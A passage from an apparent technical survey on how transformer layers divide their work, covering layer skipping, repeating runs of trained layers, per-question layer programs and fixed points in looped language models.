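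Csordás and colleagues found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten problems from GSM8K. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the additions of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed them a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them little and had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens, but it harmed the current prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half. The second half therefore seems to refine the current prediction through many fairly independent additions, without producing intermediate results for later use.

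This helps with explaining layers one at a time, at least in the second half, because the terms for interactions between layers should be small there. But someone would still have to study each of those layers, because independent additions can differ completely. The finding that every layer matters for the current prediction also suggests that none of them is superfluous.

Csordás and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48. They trained a linear map from each state of the small model to each state of the large one. States at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model, matched best. The deeper model seems to spread much the same computation over more layers, which is consistent with the smaller steps that Liu and colleagues measured. If so, an explanation of a stage may carry over between models better than an explanation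 of a layer identified by its number.

### Do harder questions use more layers?

A question with several steps, such as where someone's mother was born, should need more layers if the model has to finish each step before starting the next.

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that Llama 3.1 70B uses more of its depth on harder problems. They calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by how strongly each layer affects the processing of later tokens. The score stayed about the same across mathematics problems of different difficulty and factual questions with different numbers of steps. But they used only 20 examples per level, and small models they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps.

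Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the search to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. By *effective depth* they mean the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. They located it in three ways: where layers stop opposing the existing state and start reinforcing it, where the prediction has come halfway to its final form, and where its top five tokens begin to match the final top five. For the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, the results were:

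| Sign of the transition | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers start reinforcing the state | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Prediction is halfway to its final form | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Top five tokens begin to match | 61 | 59 | 60 |

Difficulty makes little difference in any row. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning also didn't use more of their depth for each token. But the first measure puts the transition 11 to 18 layers earlier than the other two, so they may not all measure the same thing. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the second measure put the transition at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24.

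In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used a task whose difficulty they could control exactly. The model read a story such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth" and had to say how Elizabeth is related to Michael. Each story contained two to ten family links, and the answer was always a single token. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for easier stories than for harder ones. Most smaller models showed little difference.

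They also changed one relation in a story and traced the effect with activation patching. In longer stories, information about that relation generally moved to other tokens at an earlier layer, which gave the model more layers to combine the relations. Curth and colleagues describe the evidence for models without special training as limited, and some of the patterns disappeared in stories with more varied relations.

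They suggest that Hu and colleagues missed these differences because their tasks didn't control difficulty closely and their measures averaged over all the tokens of an answer. The results of Gupta and colleagues make this plausible. In their models, punctuation and words such as "the" reached the top of the ranking in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. When an answer had several tokens, as in "New York City", the first needed more layers than the others. Averaging over a whole answer mixes tokens that settle early with tokens that settle late, so it could easily hide a difference of a few layers.

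The result for common words needs some caution, because the model may rank a word like "the" first in an early layer without using the context, and that guess can turn out to be right. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the leading candidate was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about a third of the time after the last layer. Later layers overturned roughly 80 per cent of these early guesses.

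Training can change how a model uses its depth. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, the answers to harder stories appeared at later layers, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in their training. Models trained with a lighter method that adjusted only the attention steps kept both abilities, and their answers appeared at about the same depth for easy and hard stories. Patching showed that these models still used more layers to combine information in longer stories.

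On this controlled task, the evidence so far is better for some adaptation of depth to the input than for a fixed depth. If depth does adapt, the same layer may do different work on different inputs. A layer two-thirds of the way up might already be refining the answer to a story with two links while still combining relations in a story with nine. An account of that layer based only on short stories would miss any combining it does in longer ones, even though its weights are the same in both.

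## What happens when trained layers are run a second time

When Sun and colleagues filled the middle of a model with copies of one layer, the model lost the layers that used to be there. A gentler experiment keeps every layer and runs some of them twice. In a model with eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, a second run of layers 3 to 5 gives this path:

$$0 \to 1 \to 2 \to \underbrace{3 \to 4 \to 5}_{\text{first pass}} \to \underbrace{3 \to 4 \to 5}_{\text{second pass}} \to 6 \to 7$$

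The weights stay the same. The only change is that layer 3, on its second run, receives the output of layer 5 instead of the output of layer 2.

On the first of our three views, running any middle layer a second time should do little harm. If several layers instead carry out a computation together, repeating one of them should be useless, while repeating the whole sequence should help. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about whether the natural unit is one layer or a sequence of layers.

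### Seven steps of a recipe

The best-known evidence for repeating runs of layers comes from a blog post, *LLM Neuroanatomy* by Ng (2026). Qwen2-72B, the model Ng used, has 80 layers, so there are 3,240 ways to repeat one contiguous run. To compare these versions quickly, Ng had each one answer 16 arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of a fourteen-digit number, without writing out any steps. Each version also had to predict how strongly people in social situations would feel certain emotions.

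The best choice was to repeat layers 45 to 51. Ng did this in a fine-tuned version of the model and entered it in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the company Hugging Face, where it took first place. Repetition raised the score on five of the six tests. The largest relative gain was 17.7 per cent, on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, but the average over the six tests rose by only about 1.1 points, to 44.75. Ng had not used any of the six tests in the search, so picking the best of thousands of versions can't by itself explain the gain.

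Ng had also tried running single middle layers several times, and this almost always made the model worse. Ng concluded that the seven layers are like steps in a recipe. Photocopying one step is no use, but following the whole recipe again gives the model a second chance to refine its result. On this view, training carves the middle of a model into "circuits" of several layers that work only as a whole. (Elsewhere, a circuit is a set of connected components that researchers have traced. Ng infers these circuits from scores alone.)

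Results from another model, GLM-4.7, seem to show the edges of such a circuit. Repeating a stretch of layers that started at layer 35 improved arithmetic only if the stretch ended within a window of about four layers. Shorter stretches had no effect or did harm, and longer ones lost the benefit.

Qwen2-72B itself fits the idea less well. Repeating almost any run of layers that ended before about layer 60 improved arithmetic, wherever the run started, unless it consisted only of the very first layers. If the benefit came from one indivisible circuit, repeating only part of that circuit should not have helped.

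### A single layer that did help

Ng repeated the work on Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model, in a second blog post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026). This time the search also covered combinations of several runs and single layers repeated up to eight times. Ng then retested 397 of the best versions on larger sets of 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social situations. Four of them offered the best trade-off between score and extra computation:

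| Layers run twice | Gain in arithmetic | Gain in predicting emotions |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 31–33 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 30–34 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26–33 | 0.028 | 0.101 |

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Ng takes the table as support for a circuit around layers 30 to 34. But repeating layer 33 alone gives 87 per cent of the best version's combined gain, and if the layers had to work together as a sequence, repeating just one should give almost nothing. Ng partly concedes this, joking that calling layer 33 a block "makes the story nicer". Another hobbyist's post, *One Layer, +12%* on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, also reports a substantial gain from repeating one layer, after testing 667 versions of a small model.

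The retest also shows that the small tests were unreliable. The best version gained 0.240 on the two scores combined during the search, but no version gained more than 0.129 on the larger sets. The small tests could also understate gains. With 16 social situations, repeating a single layer never raised the emotion score by more than 0.013, but with 139, repeating layer 33 raised it by 0.095. Different questions may explain some of this, since cube roots made up a smaller share of the larger arithmetic set.

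We should expect such a drop whenever someone picks the best of many versions. If 3,000 versions had no real effect and their scores varied independently by chance, the best would still score about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. Ng's versions overlap, so their scores aren't independent, but many of the top scores will still be partly due to luck. The larger tests make it likely that repetition has some effect in this model, but they don't support the claim that only whole runs work.

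### Do others find the same boundaries?

Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, a single-author preprint, looked for useful runs in smaller models and found them in different places. They lay in roughly the first quarter of the layers or the last 15 per cent, while Ng's were in the middle. The benefit also seemed to depend on the size of the model. These are the scores on a test of 250 reasoning questions, in per cent:

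| Model | Unmodified | With repeated layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0 | 42.4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 16.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2 | 54.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.8 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 48.8 |

Panuganti concludes that repetition helps models of up to about 3 billion parameters and harms those with 7 billion or more. The test is too small to establish this. Each question is worth 0.4 points, so Qwen2.5-1.5B's gain amounts to one more correct answer, and the standard error of a score near 50 per cent is about 3 points. Only TinyLlama's gain is clearly larger than chance would explain. Ng's result for a 72-billion-parameter model is also evidence against a simple rule that repetition harms large models.

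Panuganti reports that moving a repeated run by even one layer removes the benefit or does harm. In the best example, Mistral-7B, repeating layers 2 to 4 raised the score on a short reasoning test from 29.4 to 70.6 per cent, while repeating layers 2 to 6 lowered it to 23.5. All the percentages for this test are multiples of 1/17, so it probably had 17 questions, and the scores would correspond to 5, 12 and 4 right answers. That is a big difference even for such a small test. The effect was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where a run that started five layers after the best one lowered the score from 100 to 94.1 per cent, which is one wrong answer.

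Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) mapped the effects of repeating and skipping layers more systematically in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. They repeated and skipped every contiguous run of layers in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and tested it on questions from six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They found boundaries at layers 6 and 25. Accuracy collapsed when they repeated or skipped a run that included layers from both sides of layer 6, but skipping layers after layer 25 did little harm. The best run to repeat was layers 18 to 22.

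The team also turned the state after each layer into a prediction of the next token and found that these predictions changed sharply at the same two places. So the stack is divided into a few large regions, much like the phases that Jacobs and colleagues found in an image transformer. The boundaries between these regions could explain why some runs fail badly, even if the middle isn't divided into small circuits. Westerhoff and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and it comes from one model and one benchmark.

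### A second pass as extra refinement

Repetition might also help by refining the state further, as the first view suggests. If so, step size should matter, because a second pass could easily push the state too far.

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*. For every contiguous range of layers in Gemma-2-2B, they made a version of the model that runs that range three times, and tested it on WinoGrande, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. Every version did worse than the original, and some did little better than guessing. They then averaged the state after each pass with the states from earlier passes, which keeps the result closer to what the later layers normally receive. With this change, repeating layers 10 to 13 raised accuracy from 68.8 to 69.5 per cent.

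Lys and colleagues had chosen those layers by their WinoGrande score, so the other five tests are more informative. Accuracy rose on four of them, by 0.2 to 1.0 points, and fell slightly on the fifth. Each gain is smaller than the margin of error of a single score. But when they replaced the effect of the extra passes with random noise of the same size, accuracy mostly fell. A second pass therefore seems to move the state in a useful direction, although the benefit is small. The results for Llama-3-8B were less consistent, with gains on some tests and losses on others.

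Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, explain why a full second pass goes too far. A run of layers, like a single layer, adds some vector $F(x)$ to its input $x$. This looks like one step of size 1 along a path, where $F(x)$ gives the direction at each point. A full second pass takes another step of the same size, so the later layers receive a state from much further along the path than they did in training. Chen and colleagues instead divide the original step into $K$ smaller ones:

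$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}F(x_k).$$

The halving map from earlier, $H(x) = x/2 + 1$, shows the difference. Here $F(x) = 1 - x/2$. Starting from 10, one full step leads to 6 and a second leads to 4. Two half-steps lead to 8 and then to 6.5. The half-steps use the map twice but end near 6, the result of one full step.

As the steps get smaller, the result approaches about 6.85, so 6.5 follows the path more accurately than 6. This may not be an advantage, because the later layers were trained to work with 6. Chen and colleagues can also mix in some of the ordinary output, which keeps the state close to what those layers received in training.

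Their method raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro by 2.6 points, one of their largest gains. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, they varied the number of middle layers that the method repeats and averaged the results over 16 tasks:

| Layers repeated | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| all 28 | −27.73 |

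Repeating a run of four layers worked best, as Ng's account would suggest, but repeating a single layer did no harm. Results differed only slightly across runs of one to twelve layers.

We can learn more about indivisibility by comparing two orders of repetition. In the first, layers 12 to 15 run in sequence and then all four run again. In the second, each layer runs twice before the next one starts. If the four layers worked only as an unbroken sequence, the order should matter a great deal, because the second order breaks up the sequence. Chen and colleagues found that in ordinary models both orders worked about equally well. This counts against indivisible runs, although the small steps may hide a difference that full steps would reveal.

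The order did matter in *mixture-of-experts* models, where each layer routes each token to a few of its many MLPs. In these models, repeating each layer separately usually worked better than repeating the whole run. With the whole run, the state had changed slightly by the second pass, so the layers routed it to different MLPs. This result is the opposite of what the recipe predicts.

### A different path for every question

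Each question may have its own best path through the layers, and there may be no single run of layers that helps with everything. Li and colleagues proposed this in 2026 with a system called Polar. It treats the layers of a trained model as a library and generates a *program* for each question, which specifies whether to skip each segment of up to four layers, run it once or run it twice. Westerhoff and colleagues reproduced the work on six models, using 10,000 mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty.

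The search tries about 200 programs per question and checks each answer against the correct one. On the easiest level, Qwen3-8B answered 48.6 per cent of questions correctly when it ran each layer once, in order, and the search found a program that gave the correct answer for 88.5 per cent. On the hardest level, the figures were 11.2 and 46.7 per cent. Repeating layers corrected more answers than skipping them, and combining the two corrected the most.

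These figures greatly overstate what the model can do alone, because someone has to know the right answer to choose the program. Some of the 200 altered versions of a model will also get the right number by luck. For a fairer comparison, the team chose five programs that had solved many questions and applied the same five to new ones. At least one of the five was right on 43 per cent of questions, averaged over models and levels. With five random samples from the unmodified model, at least one was right on 37 per cent, so the programs do help, but much less than the search results suggest.

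When a program corrected an answer with at least two edits, undoing one of them made the answer wrong again in 45 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model. We would expect this if the edits formed a single mechanism, but also if the program had corrected the answer by luck, because any change to the path would then be another random try.

A test on MMLU-Pro helps to distinguish these explanations. Westerhoff and colleagues shuffled the answer options without changing their content. The ordinary Qwen3-8B scored 42.2 per cent before and 41.9 per cent after. On 6,866 questions that the ordinary model got wrong and a program got right, shuffling reduced the programs' accuracy from 94.2 to 17.7 per cent, where guessing among ten options would give 10 per cent. Most of the programs had found only the position of the right answer. Skipping layers 20 to 23, for example, made the model answer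 C on 76 per cent of questions, which looks like a correction whenever C is right. Ng's largest gain was on MuSR, which is also multiple-choice, and Ng does not report testing it with shuffled options.

Polar also includes a *router*, a small network that picks a program in advance, without knowing the answer. Li and colleagues reported that it improved accuracy. Westerhoff and colleagues traced the gain they could reproduce to answer format. The prompt asked for a boxed answer and showed the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder. Qwen3-8B often copied the placeholder, and Qwen2.5-3B usually started to reason and reached the 50-token limit before answering.

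On the easiest questions, Qwen2.5-3B therefore scored only 0.9 per cent. The router added 1 to 7 points, depending on the search run, whereas one fixed program applied to every question added 34 to 43. Adding one worked example, "What is 1+1?", to the prompt raised the unmodified model's score to 54.2 per cent. With that prompt, neither the router nor the fixed program helped. When the team trained a router with their own search and the better prompt, its first choice was the ordinary path for every question.

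Format could also explain part of Ng's arithmetic gains. Ng observed that models often had nearly the right number but left off the last digit or added a character that the scorer could not read. Repetition that only prevented these errors would still have raised the arithmetic score. Westerhoff and colleagues likewise found that programs corrected 64 per cent of wrong answers that were related to the right one, for instance close in value, but only 41 per cent of unrelated ones, so programs may mostly make small corrections to answers that were almost right.

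We can't infer the size of the natural unit from these programs either, because the size of the edited segments depends on the search. Single layers made up 70 to 81 per cent of the edited segments in the shortest working programs with Li and colleagues' search, but 21 to 46 per cent with Westerhoff and colleagues' own search, which used a different selection of questions. Westerhoff and colleagues think this is probably because Li and colleagues' search can edit several layers at once only in its first move. The programs that solved the most questions also edited many different parts of Qwen3-8B. If the model had a general reasoning circuit, editing one particular run of layers should have helped with most questions.

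### When training itself copies a run

After Ng's result, others trained the enlarged model further, and by early 2026 its descendants held the top four places on the leaderboard. The extra training could have produced their gains, so the rankings don't establish that repeating layers helped. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) tested this in *There Is No Free Loop*. They added repetition to trained Qwen models, trained them further, and gave the same training to copies without repetition. At 4 and 9 billion parameters, the models with repetition did no better than the copies without it. Only the model with 0.8 billion parameters benefited, and it also beat the best alternative use of the same amount of computation.

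In one kind of model, a run of layers has a better claim to be a unit. Engineers can save computation by training a shallow model and then *growing* it, which means copying some of its middle layers, inserting the copies and continuing the training. The copies start with the same weights as the originals but can then diverge, so the finished model has the same structure as any other. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared grown models with ordinary ones of equal depth. At 1.7 billion parameters, the best grown model scored 48.0 per cent on simple reasoning tasks, such as working out a variable's value after several assignments, and the ordinary one scored 34.6 per cent.

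The growth procedure worked with blocks of four layers, and in the finished model the size of the attention steps' contributions rose and fell in a cycle of four layers. When Kapl and colleagues ran a middle block of a grown model again, accuracy rose on some of the reasoning tasks, by as much as a factor of two, although the model had never been trained to repeat layers. A run of layers can therefore become worth repeating as a whole. In this case it did so because the training procedure had copied layers into the middle of the model, which ordinary training does not do.

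## Does one set of weights do the same thing on every pass?

Ng and the others who repeated layers used models trained to run each layer once. A looped transformer repeats its layers during training too, so its weights have to work on every pass. It is also the cleanest test of our question, because its copies are exact. If two passes through the same layers do different things, the difference must come from the state that enters the layers.

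### Two ways to build a loop

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) presented Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Of its eight distinct layers, the first two process the text, the next four run repeatedly, and the last two turn the final state into a prediction. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) counts $2 + 4r + 2$ layers for $r$ passes through the looped layers. With 32 passes, the average during Huginn's training, the model runs 132 layers in total.

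Huginn's loop starts from random numbers, which contain nothing about the text. Every pass therefore receives the output of the opening layers again, along with the current state. If $e$ is that output, $F$ the looped layers and $h_t$ the state after $t$ passes, then

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, e).$$

Ouro, a family of models from ByteDance, has no opening or closing layers and no re-injection. The 1.4-billion-parameter version runs all 24 of its layers four times, so that $h_{t+1} = F(h_t)$. The text enters once, as the starting state, and later passes have access only to what the state retains of it. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call Ouro's design a *carry loop* and Huginn's a *re-read loop*.

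### A cycle of fixed points

If the state at the end of each pass stops changing, every layer's output stops changing too. For example, consider a loop of two layers, where the first halves its input and adds 1, and the second adds 3. Starting from 0, the outputs are 1, 4, 3, 6, 4, 7, 4.5, 7.5 and so on. The first layer's output approaches 5 and the second layer's approaches 8. If the first layer were repeated by itself, its output would approach 2 instead, so where a layer settles depends on the other layers in its loop.

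Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, prove this for loops of any length. With two layers $B_1$ and $B_2$, a fixed point $h^*$ of the loop satisfies $B_2(B_1(h^*)) = h^*$. Apply $B_1$ to both sides and write $y$ for $B_1(h^*)$:

$$B_1(B_2(y)) = y.$$

So $y$, the state between the two layers, is also a fixed point of the same loop if the loop starts one layer later. The state follows a *cycle* that repeats on every pass.

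The attention patterns must then settle as well. A head's matrices are the same on every pass, so only a change in its input can change where it attends. Blayney and colleagues show that the change in a layer's attention pattern from one pass to the next is at most a constant times the change in the layer's input.

They tested whether trained models behave this way by running 256 GSM8K problems, with their solutions, through four looped models. For each layer, they measured how far the state after each pass was from the state after 128 passes. The distance quickly fell close to zero in Huginn, in a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one, and in Parcae, a smaller model that also re-reads its input. About 0.02 per cent of tokens in Huginn failed to reach a fixed point, for example because their states kept oscillating. A long system prompt raised this to 0.14 per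 cent. The exact figures depend on hand-set thresholds, but such tokens were rare with other thresholds too.

The state of the fourth model, Ouro 1.4B, kept drifting and never reached a fixed point. But the model's attention patterns were still similar from one pass to the next over the first eight passes.

### Each pass replays the stages of a model

Lad and colleagues described stages that an ordinary model goes through once, from its first layer to its last. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models go through similar stages on every pass. Among other things, they measured how evenly each layer spreads its attention over the earlier tokens, from 0 if it attends to a single token to 1 if it attends to all of them equally. This score rises and falls from layer to layer, and the pattern repeats on the next pass.

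In Ouro, one pass has a profile like that of an entire Llama model, although ByteDance trained Ouro from scratch. In the converted models, the opening and closing layers keep the first and last stages of the original model, and the loop repeats the middle stages. Huginn's profile doesn't resemble any ordinary model's in the comparison. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to Huginn's normalisation, which rescales the residual stream at every layer.

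Ouro has no closing layers, so every pass has to end in a state from which the model can predict a token. Predictions read from Ouro's intermediate states became less accurate in the early layers of each pass after the first, then recovered. The early layers apparently turn the finished prediction back into a form that the middle layers can use.

Olszowiec and colleagues asked the same question about single attention heads in eight looped models. They described each head in the last looped layer by eight statistics about where it attends. They then divided the distance a head's description moved between passes by the distance between different heads' descriptions. A ratio of 0 means a head's role is fixed, while a ratio near 1 means the head changes about as much between passes as it differs from other heads. The ratios ranged from 0.02 to 0.44. Ouro-1.4B had the highest ratio, which fell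 to 0.24 after the team subtracted the drift shared by all heads.

These results support using one description of a layer for all passes, but it has to be fairly coarse, because a layer can keep its place in the cycle while the content it works on changes a great deal. In the same layer of Ouro-1.4B, attention to a phrase that states the answer to a question rose 16-fold within two passes. In Huginn, simple classifiers trained on the states of successive passes got better at answering science questions for about ten passes.

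### Why some loops settle

To explain why most of these loops settle, Blayney and colleagues split a pass into a linear part and a remainder:

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e).$$

The matrix $A$ determines how the old state carries over, $B$ determines how the re-injected input enters, and $R$ is the nonlinear remainder, which comes from attention and the MLPs. If $R$ is zero and we start the loop from two different states, each pass multiplies the difference between them by $A$. The difference is certain to shrink to zero only if the *spectral radius* $\rho(A)$, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $A$, is below 1. For the halving map, $A$ is the number ½, so its spectral radius is also ½.

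Without re-injection, the layers only add to the old state, so $A$ is the identity matrix and $\rho(A)$ is exactly 1. With re-injection, a learned matrix mixes the old state with $e$, and its spectral radius can be smaller. These are the values in four trained models:

| Model | $\rho(A)$ |
|---|---|
| Huginn | 0.24 |
| Converted TinyLlama | 0.45 |
| Converted Llama | 0.48 |
| Converted OLMo-2 | 0.52 |

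At 0.52, the linear part alone shrinks a difference to roughly 7 per cent of its original size in four passes. The value for Huginn is only suggestive, because Huginn normalises its state and the equation doesn't strictly hold for it.

In the other models too, the spectral radius alone can't tell us whether the chain settles, because the condition ignores $R$. For example, if we count everything that the halving map adds to its input as part of $R$, then $A$ is 1, but the chain still settles at 2 because $R$ does the shrinking.

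An experiment gives better evidence that $A$ matters. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with a single number, $\rho$, in place of the matrix $A$. They used 8 passes on average and at most 16 in training, then ran the models for up to 128. With $\rho = 0.25$, the stages stayed as they were at the 16th pass. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing, the stages drifted, and predictions got worse beyond the depths used in training.

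Ouro-1.4B also gets worse when it runs for more passes than in training. Olszowiec and colleagues ran it for six passes instead of four, and its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt fell from 60.5 to 58.0 per cent. The larger Ouro-2.6B has no re-injection either, but its state settled for 93 to 96 per cent of tokens, compared with 10 to 19 per cent in Ouro-1.4B. "Settled" here has the weaker meaning that the last steps were less than a quarter as long as the first. Six passes are also too few to tell whether the larger model's state would stay settled for 128.

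### Passes that make different amounts of progress

Several teams have used tasks in which every intermediate step has a known answer, because with natural text we don't know what a model should have worked out after each pass. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, used walks on a graph. The input lists which node follows each node and gives a starting node, and the model has to find where a walk of eight steps ends. They trained two small models with two looped layers each, one to answer in eight passes and the other in six. They scored only the final answer during training.

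The team then read out the model's current answer after every pass. The eight-pass model mostly advanced one node per pass on one walk and mostly two on another. The six-pass model had to fit eight steps into six passes and moved at irregular speeds. Once the models reached the right node, they stayed there even when the team kept the loop running.

How much a pass achieves depends partly on how many passes the model had in training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, gave looped transformers a sequence of $n$ operations, such as reorderings of four objects, and asked for the combined result at every position. The models solved the sequence from left to right, at a steady speed:

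| Passes allowed in training | Positions solved per pass |
|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4.00 |

All four rows come from the same architecture and task. The models worked only as fast as their training required, which Zhang and colleagues call the budget law. The law has exceptions. On an easier task, deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, the models never slowed below about one position per pass, however many passes were available.

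*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in walks on a cycle of 16 nodes. The researchers trained linear classifiers to detect each intermediate node in the model's state. A model with at least as many passes as steps usually took about one step per pass, while one with four passes for eight steps took several at once. But even a model with eight passes for eight steps had an uneven pace, taking about two passes for the first step and later taking two steps in one pass.

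One experiment tested whether the model uses these states by replacing its state partway through with one from a walk that began at a different node. In two of three training runs, a swap after the second pass or later always made the model finish the other walk. In the third run, the swap did not always work until after the sixth pass.

A 32-layer model without shared weights solved the same task differently. None of the nodes after the start was detectable in its first 25 layers, and all of them became detectable between layers 26 and 30. So sharing weights made a step-by-step solution more likely on this task, but it didn't determine the size of the steps.

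These are small models trained on artificial tasks. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* found only limited evidence of a step-by-step chain in Huginn. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the method of reading the states may partly explain this result. They also suggest that training Huginn with a varying number of passes may not favour a fixed amount of progress per pass.

### Selecting what the next pass does

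If the state determines how far a pass advances, then changing the state should change the number of steps. Wu and colleagues tested this by freezing the six-pass model and inserting a linear map $J$ before one extra pass:

$$h_7 = F(J(h_6)).$$

$J$ acts on each token's vector separately, so it can't collect information about the graph from other tokens. The frozen layers still have to do that. The team fitted one map to make the extra pass move one step beyond the answer, and another to make it move two steps. On new graphs, the results were:

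| Map before the extra pass | Intended move | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | One step | 48.2% |
| One-step map | One step | 99.6% |
| Two-step map | Two steps | 98.2% |

The same frozen layers can therefore carry out either move almost without error, depending on the state they receive.

To test how the state makes this selection, the team copied the second layer's attention patterns, but not its values, from a run with the two-step map into a run with the one-step map. The share of two-step answers rose from 0.1 to 65.9 per cent. Copying in the other direction raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5 to 78.5 per cent. The choice between the two moves therefore depends largely on where the heads attend, but not entirely, or the shares would have been close to 100 per cent.

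A similar experiment worked in Ouro-2.6B. Wu and colleagues lightly trained it on sentences about a letter that passes from person to person, with questions about up to four transfers. They then froze the model and fitted a map for up to eight transfers. The model answered 251 of 256 questions about eight transfers correctly with the map and none without it. When they copied only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the runs with the map into runs without it, the model answered 248 correctly.

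$J$ might add a new ability instead of selecting an existing one. To test this, the team trained pairs of eight-pass graph models that differed only in their training signal. One model in each pair had to give the right node after every pass, and the other only at the end. With the one-step map, the models trained on every pass were right in 100 per cent of cases, and the others in 66.5 per cent. With the two-step map, the models trained on every pass were right in 13.2 per cent of cases, and the others in 50.5 per cent. So maps of the same form, fitted in the same way, performed very differently depending on what the frozen layers had learned.

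Selection becomes unreliable when the maps are used repeatedly. Two consecutive one-step moves succeeded in 93.6 per cent of cases. A one-step move followed by a two-step move succeeded in 65.3 per cent, and the reverse order in 74.5 per cent, although both should end at the same node. After eight passes with mixed maps, accuracy was 10.1 per cent, about the same as guessing among ten nodes. Wu and colleagues had fitted each map to states from the unmodified model, but a controlled pass probably produces slightly different states, a problem that also affects chained descriptions of layers.

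### What a settled pass can't show

Blayney and colleagues found passes that repeat and Wu and colleagues found passes that differ, but the findings are compatible because they mostly concern different parts of a run. At a fixed point, $h^* = F(h^*, e)$, so every later pass receives the same state and does the same thing, and an accurate account of one of these passes covers them all.

However, similarity between passes at a fixed point isn't evidence of what the earlier passes did. Zhang and colleagues prove that once a loop has reached a fixed point, skipping passes has no effect and any two passes respond to small changes in the same way, whatever happened earlier. They trained 64 small models, all with perfect accuracy on sequences of the training length. On longer sequences, accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and the usual measures of similarity between passes didn't predict which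 models would do well. A better predictor was whether a model finished its left-to-right computation within the passes it had.

Engineers can already use the simplicity of the settled part to save memory. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) points out that the fixed-point equation involves only the end state, so near a fixed point this state can replace the whole path. With five passes, the paper's method of sharing stored attention data between passes cut the memory needed for that data to a third. In the models best suited to the method, average scores stayed within 0.4 points of the original.

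Even at a fixed point, the account covers only what the weights do with that one state. The graph models trained only on final answers kept their answer when Wu and colleagues ran a ninth pass. But the same layers often moved one or two steps when $J$ changed the state, so studying only the ninth pass could wrongly suggest that they simply copy the answer. To explain what the weights can do, we have to know which states reach them.

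How much this matters for a language model depends on how early its predictions stop changing. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded when the top-ranked token stopped changing. In six of their eight models, it had stopped by the end of the first pass for 76 to 89 per cent of the tokens in an answer. In Huginn, the figure was only 33 per cent, and reaching 90 per cent took 8 to 11 of the 16 passes. The results were almost the same for harder mathematics problems. Like the averages that Curth and colleagues criticised, however, these figures could hide a few difficult tokens that need the later passes.

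A stable top-ranked token also doesn't mean that the passes have become simple. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used linear maps to predict how a state within the loop affects the model's output. The maps failed across pass boundaries in Ouro and over more than about two passes in Huginn. A linear account that works within one pass may not work for the whole run, even though every pass uses the same weights.

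### Should every pass have exactly the same weights?

In one image transformer, the same weights did different things on different passes. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to run a single layer 12 times. It classified 77.9 per cent of images correctly, compared with 78.9 per cent for a model with 12 different layers and ten times as many parameters. The single-layer model's heads were best at locating the main object about halfway through the passes, while classification kept improving until the last pass. A given neuron responded strongly to images with simple textures in early passes and to images with more structured patterns in later ones.

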